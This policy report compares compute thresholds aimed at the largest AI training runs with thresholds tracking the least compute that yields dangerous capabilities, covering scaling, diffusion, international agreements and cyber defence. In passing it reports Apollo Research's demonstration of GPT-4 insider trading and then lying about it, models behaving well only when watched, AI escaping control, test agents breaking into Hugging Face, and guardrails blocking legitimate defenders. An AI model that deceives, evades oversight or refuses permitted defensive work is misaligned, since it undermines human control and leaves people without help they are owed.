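# Frontier ceilings and capability floors: which training runs compute rules should target for accident and misuse risk

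## Training compute, ceilings and floors

Compute governance is the use of computing power to influence AI development. Developers train the most capable AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023, legislators have written and researchers have proposed rules that apply to a model according to how much computation its developer used to train it. Concern about AI systems slipping out of their developers' control favours rules that target the largest training runs, whose results are hard to predict. Concern about terrorists and criminals favours a much lower threshold, set at the least computation that could produce a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

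Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format chips use to store fractions. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to speed, the number of these operations a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

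*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Over a year, the total is very nearly 10²² FLOP, so one A100 running for a year is a convenient reference for the powers of ten in policy papers.

| Training compute (FLOP) | A100 chips running for a year at rated speed | Approximate chip rental, 2024 |
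| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 1 | $7,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | $700,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | $7 million |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | $70 million |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | $700 million |

Each step in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is a hundred times the size of a run of 10²⁵. The costs are scaled from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. They assumed a rental price they call rather optimistic, and they left out salaries and all computation outside the main run. The chip counts are optimistic too, since real runs fall short of the rated speed, although newer chips are much faster than the A100.

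For scale, training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates.

### Why more compute has brought more capability

During training, a model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict data better. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers call the remaining error the loss. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add training compute, provided that the model and its training data grow in step. These regularities, called scaling laws, gave companies a reason to spend on training compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

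Loss matters because lower loss has tended to bring new practical abilities, though unevenly. During OpenAI's development of GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but versions trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP did far better than chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. The objection has some force, but for many tasks only an exact answer is useful. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a model can complete a cyberattack has little use for a measure of how close it came.

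In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of reasoning in written steps. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels. This is one developer's account of its own models. Loss is also not a direct measure of compute, since better training methods lower it too.

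Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this kind of loss reflects only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems by being rewarded for success. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of general capability (137 against 149).

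Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the comparison is stronger evidence against loss as a measure than against training compute, but only if training compute includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning, the further training that follows it, usually took only about 1% as much compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that can fail, now that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have become more important. It is now safer to define training compute as the total across all stages of training.

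### Why regulators count operations

Compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Heim and colleagues, summarising a 2024 report by Sastry and eighteen co-authors (several of them OpenAI employees), give four reasons. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Chips are physical, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with data and algorithms. Anyone with access to the hardware can count the chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can design and make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and some steps in the supply chain depend on a single company.

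A developer can work out a run's training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so when the run will cost millions of dollars. Regulators can therefore impose duties before a model exists, such as protecting it from theft during training, whereas capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to manipulate, because training with less of it, using the same methods, produces a weaker model.

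*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes depend on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders are very unsure how much compute even the leading models took. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates these models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Days later, IT之家 reports, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. Both statements may be true, since a few Claude models could be much larger, but outsiders have little means of checking either.

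Even a perfect count of training compute would only be a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. All of these correlations are imperfect, and the last is perhaps the weakest, because the danger from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Some small models may therefore be more dangerous than some large ones.

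Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine what safeguards those models need. The principle is that the weight of a duty should match the quality of the evidence. Exceeding a crude threshold can justify inexpensive obligations, like notifying the government and running tests, or precautions that the regulator may later lift. Expensive and permanent obligations should wait for better evidence. Heim and Koessler compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and carry out a full study only if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is less enthusiastic but reaches a similar view, that if governments use training compute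 thresholds at all, these may work best as an inexpensive first screen.

When a compute threshold serves as a first screen, nobody examines the training runs below it. How much this weakness matters depends on the harm.

### Accidents and misuse

In this debate, an accident is unintended harm caused by a developer's own system. This includes ordinary malfunction, but the case that worries people most is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developer did not give it and escapes correction. In an early, harmless demonstration at a British government summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, showed that GPT-4 could engage in insider trading and then lie about it without being instructed to do either.

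Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system, which may be working exactly as designed. The drug-discovery program MegaSyn normally searched for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, it found tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, covered both risks. It described models that could make it easier for non-experts to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human control through deception. The two risks can overlap, as when a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank and then cannot stop it. The distinction is still useful for compute rules, because an accident can happen only where someone has built or is running a system, whereas anyone who can get hold of one can misuse it.

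### Ceilings and floors

In this report, a frontier ceiling is a rule that applies to the largest training runs. Most writers call such rules compute caps or compute thresholds. A ceiling can be a cap, which forbids runs above a certain size, or a trigger, which allows them but imposes duties such as reporting, testing or obtaining a licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly sorts proposals for international agreements into "strict" thresholds, which prohibit an activity, and "regulated" ones, which require licensing or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it covers give numbers, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four combine a cap at 10²⁷ with a trigger at 10²⁵.

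This thousandfold spread probably reflects more than different degrees of caution. GPT-4 exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP about twentyfold in 2023, so a cap there would halt not only the next record-breaking run but also models that many companies can already build. A rule can therefore take the form of a ceiling even if its number was chosen with much smaller runs in mind. Heim and Koessler mention a ceiling that stays at the frontier because the rule sets it at the size of the largest run to date, or a tenth of that, so it rises as runs grow.

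A capability floor is the least compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability at a given date. It depends on the capability and on how someone obtains the model. Training a model from scratch takes the most compute, and training one with the help of an existing stronger model takes less. A person who downloads a finished model needs no training compute, only enough compute to run it. No one can observe a floor directly. The smallest run known to have produced a capability gives only an upper bound on the floor, because a run with a tenth as much compute might also produce it.

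Ceilings and floors also move for different reasons. A ceiling is a rule, so it moves only when someone changes it or, if it tracks the frontier, when someone trains a larger model. A floor falls whenever researchers find a better training method. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for a dangerous capability, its floor would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two and a half years. Cheaper chips don't change the floor in FLOP, but they let more people afford to reach it.

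According to Heim and colleagues, the harm that falling training costs do to compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the strongest ones at any time will probably come from a few developers, whom a government can find and supervise through their chips. But a fixed level of capability costs less to reach every year, until this supervision no longer covers everyone who has it. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition fails once the floor for some dangerous capability drops below the ceiling.

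If a compute threshold stays at the level of the largest training runs, it can miss models with a dangerous capability once that capability takes less compute to reach. Lowering the threshold to match keeps those models covered, but it also brings in more start-ups and university laboratories every year, most of them with no harmful purpose, and the regulator has to monitor them all.

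## Why loss-of-control concerns point at the largest training runs

A threshold that always covers only the largest training runs leaves all smaller runs unexamined. People whose main worry is loss of control can accept that gap if they believe that unforeseen abilities appear first in the largest runs, that few organisations can carry out such runs, and that preventing a dangerous model is easier than containing one. The first two beliefs favour watching the frontier, but the third supports a broader rule, similar in many ways to the rules needed to address misuse.

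### Unforeseen abilities

Developers often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason governments use compute as a proxy for capability. Regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but by the time a regulator sees them, the model may already have caused harm or been stolen.

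*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but one may soon acquire. Because the leading companies have made their best models by scaling up, the article predicts that such abilities will probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before them. This fits Pachocki's account of OpenAI's models, which gained cybersecurity and mathematical abilities unpredictably.

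An unforeseen ability can cause an accident as soon as the model exists. A model with an undiscovered ability to deceive, for example, could cause trouble while its developer is still testing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the race among AI companies, calls this danger "step hazard," the risk a developer takes by moving up to a more capable model that nobody has yet studied. Step hazard grows with every increase in capability. Training a tenth model at a familiar level adds none, so a regulator concerned only with step hazard could ignore every developer behind the leader.

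That is a mathematical assumption, and it probably makes the followers look safer than they are. Two models with similar test scores can pursue different aims, so a developer that reaches a capability level others have already reached may still not know what aims its own model has.

In the same analysis, a company at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. If the company slows down, it still receives new chips, so it has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. The extra chips help if they go to safety research, but they could also speed up the next step in capability.

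New abilities don't always come from more pretraining, as OpenAI's o3 showed. The Transformer article, published when such reasoning models were new, suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. It also mentions versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill, that would have required tests of any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The article acknowledges that this clause is a fudge. The clause also gives up the main advantage of counting operations, because a regulator can find out whether a model has similar abilities only after it is trained.

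### Few developers

Belfield estimates that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Each can do only one or two frontier runs a year, since a run takes months and occupies much of the company's computing power. If past growth continued, a run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of H100-class data-centre chips and about as much electricity as a city of a million people. No university, start-up or open-source group could raise the money. For the companies that could, complying with safety rules would cost little compared with the run itself.

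The number of developers a rule covers depends on whether its threshold is fixed or rises with the largest training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) extrapolated the trends of 2017 to 2023 and forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 in April 2025. When they instead counted models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35. These are counts of models, and one company may release several. The steady count also assumes that the largest runs keep growing.

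Belfield acknowledges that the case could weaken if the gains from scale ended, algorithms improved greatly, or new methods made it possible to train one model across many scattered sites. Better algorithms let more developers reach any given capability, but the leaders keep their hold on the frontier because they can apply the same improvements to far more chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier while cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost of training to a fixed level of capability about a thousandfold in five years. At that pace, a model that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $70,000 five years later.

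Still, restraining a few leaders could slow those behind them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and weaker models and algorithms to steal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are less hopeful about what a country can achieve alone. They guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two views are compatible, because a follower can catch up with a leader that has stopped but then has no one to copy and must make its own discoveries. Neither source has measured how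 much this would slow it.

### Preventing and containing

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues for prevention. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI, while running the finished model may take only a few. A government that wants to stop a training run therefore has to find thousands of chips working together, usually in a large data centre. Stopping people from running the model would require it to watch clusters thousands of times smaller.

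Deleting the model does not solve the problem. A trained model is a file, and the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save it repeatedly. Barnett argues that even if a company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival government. Tamper-proof records of the training would not prove it either, because someone might have extracted the model by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips. The developer would be better placed to do this than any outside thief.

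Once a dangerous model exists, governments would at least have to monitor how its developer uses it and keep watching for theft, which may already have happened. If the developer or a thief publishes the model and it runs on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, stopping its use becomes nearly impossible. Barnett notes that the sharp contrast between training and running models is a feature of current methods and may not last.

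The argument about containment applies to dangers other than loss of control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as easy to copy and just as cheap to run. The argument is a reason to stop dangerous models before training, whatever size of run produces them, so it favours a rule on the largest runs only as long as smaller runs can't produce such models.

### How wide is "catastrophically dangerous"?

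Whether danger stays at the frontier depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett uses a broad definition, in which a model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. He includes models that help develop others because a model able to do AI research could find better training methods just by running, without a large training run that a regulator could notice.

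This moves the target to smaller training runs. A model that helps to build a dangerous system presumably takes less compute to train than the system itself, so a ceiling set where a takeover becomes possible would come too late. The frontier may still be the right place to look first, because a leading company will probably train the first model that can do AI research well. But a smaller developer's equivalent model, trained a few years later, would also meet the definition.

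A weak helper seems to add little danger while the leaders keep advancing, since they already have stronger ones. But if an agreement has stopped the leaders, a helper trained outside it could be the main threat to the agreement.

The clause about modification would also require a regulator to judge the original model by what others could turn it into, because fine-tuning has usually taken so little compute that a threshold applied to the modification alone would miss it.

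It is also unclear which existing models the definition covers. Barnett treats current systems as safe enough to keep using. But in 2025 Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, noted that some large technology companies claimed AI was already writing a substantial fraction of their code. Whether writing code for AI companies counts as substantial help is a matter of judgement, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous development by itself. On a strict reading, some models already in use might qualify, and a ceiling on future training would not restrict them.

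### Ceilings that rise and ceilings that fall

A frontier ceiling can be relative or absolute. A relative ceiling rises with the leading models. An absolute ceiling forbids a level of capability, using a FLOP threshold as a proxy that has to fall as training methods improve. Kumar and Manning instead use "absolute" for a fixed FLOP threshold. A fixed threshold soon stops tracking either the frontier or a level of capability, because more models exceed it each year and the models just below it become more capable.

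Both ideas appeared early. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed a global cap on training compute and a requirement that developers demonstrate acceptable safety before critical experiments. They later drafted a treaty under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Those states could raise or lower the threshold, so they would be choosing between the two kinds of ceiling.

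The Transformer article offers the clearest plan for a relative ceiling. Leading models tend to arrive in waves of similar size and ability, such as the one that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. A regulator would set a threshold just above the current wave and test every model in the next one for dangerous abilities such as self-replication or helping with biological weapons. If the tests found none, the regulator would raise the threshold and wait for the following wave. Only a handful of rich companies would have to comply at any time, and restrictions on a model would depend on its test results rather than the compute used to train it.

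This reasoning holds while every wave passes. If the largest models made with today's methods are harmless, smaller ones made with the same methods probably are too, so the regulator can stop worrying about them. But if tests find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, smaller runs become a concern. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At those rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce the same ability in somewhere between seven months and two years. The regulator would then need to lower the threshold over time. The article mentions whether thresholds should eventually fall but doesn't pursue it, since its subject is how to spot new abilities when they first appear.

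Another difficulty is that tests examine finished models. Barnett argues that by then it is too late to stop a dangerous one, because nobody can be sure of getting rid of it. Belfield proposes that before a frontier run, a company submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. A regulator might eventually have to approve the run, as some regulators do for rocket launches. But the company would have to predict what the model will be able to do, and the reason for watching large runs in the first place was that this is hard to predict. The company might do better to train in stages and test the model at each one, so that a warning comes before the run is finished.

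Supporters of an absolute ceiling want it in place before any model fails a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave an early statement of the idea in his 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for a worldwide ceiling on the compute used to train any AI system. He wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He said he might exempt systems trained solely on biology problems and kept away from internet text, but would drop the exemption if it caused any complication. The exemption makes sense only if the danger lies in systems that talk and plan, because someone worried about misuse would put biological models near the top of the list to watch.

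Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends strict limits on private ownership of chips in the same way, arguing that a limit set too high would lead to everyone's death, while one set too low would deprive a few people of interesting projects.

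The argument from unequal errors is strong for people who think extinction is likely, but weaker for those who think it very unlikely. The burden of caution also grows as the limit falls and reaches more laboratories and businesses. According to the same website, the need for enormous amounts of computing power won't last forever.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, to keep the capability floor from moving. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such restriction. He suggests it might work because few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. However, checking what people are thinking about is harder than counting chips, and interviewing human scientists would serve little purpose if AI systems could do the research themselves.

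### Can strong systems restrain weak ones?

The economist Robin Hanson questions both kinds of ceiling in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a September 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Rules that cover only the most powerful systems at any given time, and relax as others catch up, might make sense if the only risk is that the most powerful systems escape control. Weaker systems would then matter less, because stronger ones might restrain them.

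A relative ceiling therefore depends on the strongest systems staying under human control and being good enough at restraining weaker ones. Anyone who supports a ceiling out of fear that the strongest systems will escape has reason to doubt the first condition. Passing tests would ease that doubt, but tests can miss a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

The second condition depends on how much a compute advantage helps in a contest. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) explains that models may converge in ability as they grow because they all approach the same fixed target, the patterns of human text. The paper makes this case less confidently for models that learn from rewards or from data they generate themselves. In competitive games, a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might pull steadily further ahead of its opponent, although the gains may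 shrink as play approaches perfection. Games are also easier than guarding a society. The stronger player only has to win most of the time, but a defender against a rogue system with access to dangerous tools may need to win every time.

Hanson adds that even a relative ceiling has to cover more organisations if it works. When a rule holds back the leaders, others catch up, and more organisations can build a system as strong as the strongest. Kumar and Manning's steady count of 14 to 16 models a year would not hold under such a rule, because it depends on the leaders continuing to pull away from the rest. A relative ceiling that only requires tests can keep applying to a few organisations, but one that stops the leaders becomes an absolute ceiling and must also cover those that catch up.

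Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, plausibly three- to thirtyfold. Because this is the cost of using models, it is better evidence about how many people can run a capable system than about how many can train one. He expects the scope of any rule on a fixed level of power to grow quickly and without obvious limit, extending from specialised chips to other hardware and perhaps to most software.

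He also objects that people learn to control things mostly by trying to control examples of them, so keeping powerful AI from existing would make it hard to learn how to control it. Under Barnett's plan, researchers could still study existing models, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that safety knowledge gained now will still apply to later, stronger systems. If that assumption is wrong, a long halt would improve safety less than its supporters hope.

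An absolute ceiling avoids the bet on the strongest systems, but it has to follow a capability floor. As that floor falls, the legal figure has to fall too, as it would for a rule against models that help make weapons. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. People worried about loss of control may have more time before that point than people worried about misuse, since a system able to overpower its makers probably takes more compute to train than one able to help a terrorist. That advantage shrinks as the definition of danger includes more helpers and modifiable models.

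## Why misuse concerns point at the least compute that suffices

People worried about misuse have to think about capability floors because a criminal does not need the strongest AI model, only one good enough for the crime. If the criminal can get such a model, it does not matter that a leading company has a far better one, unless the better one can help stop the attack.

### From one attacker to a floor

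Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sets out the usual reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and at some point these skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner broadly accepts this reasoning but rejects the conclusion some people draw from it, that governments must keep such models out of general circulation indefinitely.

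Because one successful attack is enough, the number of people who could try matters a great deal. Suppose each owner of a dangerous model, whether an organisation or a person, has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using it for an attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 1% with ten owners and about 63% with a thousand. The real risk probably grows faster than this at first, because the earliest owners are large companies with a lot to lose, while later ones include people who wanted the model in order to misuse it.

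However, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a biological attacker needs not only a model but also materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Where these other resources are scarce, a falling compute floor adds less risk than the drop in compute alone would suggest. Cyberattacks face fewer such obstacles.

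In Toner's terms, rules against misuse aim at a fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, rather than a frontier target. She compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

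### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computation, which buys *b* operations. They write this as b = fₕ(i), where fₕ is hardware price performance, or how many operations a given sum buys. Training turns the operations into performance, p = fₐ(b), where fₐ is algorithmic efficiency. Putting the two together gives

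p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Performance here means a direct measure such as loss, and the authors assume that a capability appears once performance passes a certain level.

Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $7 million at 2024 rental prices. If a dollar later buys twice as many operations and a new method needs half as many, the cost falls to a quarter, $1.75 million, while the floor in FLOP only halves. A regulator who counts operations will therefore underestimate how much more affordable the capability has become.

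These improvements shift the whole curve on a graph of performance against spending. Pilz and colleagues name two consequences. The access effect is the shift measured horizontally, where a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is the same shift measured vertically, where a fixed budget buys more performance.

The paper illustrates this with three actors and an unspecified "Capability X". A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, spends a moderate amount. An individual or small research group spends very little. At first none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual or small group. By the time the secondary actor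 has Capability X, the large investor may have a more dangerous Capability Y.

The model also implies that if the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and the cost of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the follower reaches that capability log R / log r years later. The table applies this to three invented budgets. The fourfold yearly fall in cost corresponds to the CNAS projection of a thousandfold fall over five years.

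| Actor | Training budget | Lag if costs fall fourfold a year | Lag if costs fall tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large compute investor | $100 million | none | none |
| Secondary actor | $1 million | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| Individual | $10,000 | 6.6 years | 4 years |

Faster progress shortens the time others take to reach the leader's current performance, even if the leader stays just as far ahead. A company can therefore be confident of keeping its commercial lead while the time to prepare for misuse of its latest discovery shrinks.

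These figures assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. In practice, the leading developers have raised their budgets much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. Both trends lengthen the lag. But if a model's weights are published or stolen, the lag ends at once for anyone who has the weights and enough compute to run the model. Real lags can therefore be much shorter than those in the table.

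### Why leaders stay ahead

In the model, larger budgets keep the leaders ahead only as long as extra spending improves performance in useful ways. Classifiers of handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent heavily on a better one would gain almost nothing. Once leaders approach such a ceiling, the performance effect helps them little, but the access effect continues and smaller actors catch up. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar result.

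Ceilings can come from the task as well as from the technology. A program that only needs to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Some dangerous tasks may be like this too. Once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, a better model may be little more help to an attacker. The leaders' continuing progress would then offer protection only if someone could use the better models for defence.

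### The frontier as an alarm

If large investors reach new capabilities first, governments can learn from tests of their models what smaller developers will be able to do later. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Pilz and colleagues want governments to require leading developers to test their models and share the results, so that others can use this time to prepare.

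A frontier ceiling that triggers testing is therefore useful against misuse as well as accidents. It would catch the first models with a dangerous capability, and the tests would give early warning that smaller models could follow, even though the ceiling would not cover those models.

The warning can also come late, if malicious users discover what a released model can do before its developer does. For some biological tools there might be no warning at all, because testing the largest language models would not reveal what those tools can do. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, note that specialised models which predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help weapons makers without needing much training compute. The first AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

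Better forecasting can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. She praised companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people with such tasks, since the results could let defenders start work before the capability had fully arrived.

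### Can better models defend against weaker ones?

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage for defence. A stronger model could find software weaknesses before a weaker model exploited them. Even near a performance ceiling, a company with far more chips could run many more copies of its model than an attacker could.

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, to a small group of organisations so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures as of 22 May. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which 1,587 had turned out to be real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 of these to the software's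 maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes quickly enough.

The project had been running for only about six weeks, and Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so the figures are weak evidence of how many flaws people will eventually fix. They do show that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. Fewer than 5% of the confirmed serious flaws had patches, and attackers could use a similar model to find the unpatched ones.

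*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains why repairs take longer. Developers have to test each patch carefully because a faulty one can cause major disruption, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to install new tools. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. They compare a buffer without such work to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people had taken them.

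Restrictions on leading models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial frontier models for help. According to Aspen Digital, safety guardrails blocked the requests, and the investigators turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves.

The longer history of cybersecurity is more encouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, note that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale beyond human ability. Anyone could download the tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a while on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Their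 evidence suggests that defenders can win eventually, though it doesn't rule out a few damaging years first.

Pilz and colleagues make an exception for fields that favour the attacker, and biotechnology is their main example. Even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In such cases, better models or more chips give defenders little help. Defence can also require powers that people would be reluctant to grant. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for instance, might mean monitoring their private messages.

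### Restrict the spread or adapt to it

If the frontier gives some warning, governments still have to decide how to use the time. Toner opposes a long-term policy of preventing misuse by keeping dangerous models from malicious actors, which would involve tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She thinks this would be ineffective and would threaten freedom, because the authorities would have to watch more people every year. Chip export controls might limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement. She would rather use the time to strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains.

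Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case more systematically in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish between changing what AI systems can do or who can have them, and adapting the rest of society to the capabilities that exist. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder or less attractive, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage when it does succeed. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the first could mean international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, the second could mean AI tools that find and repair weaknesses, and the third could mean backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

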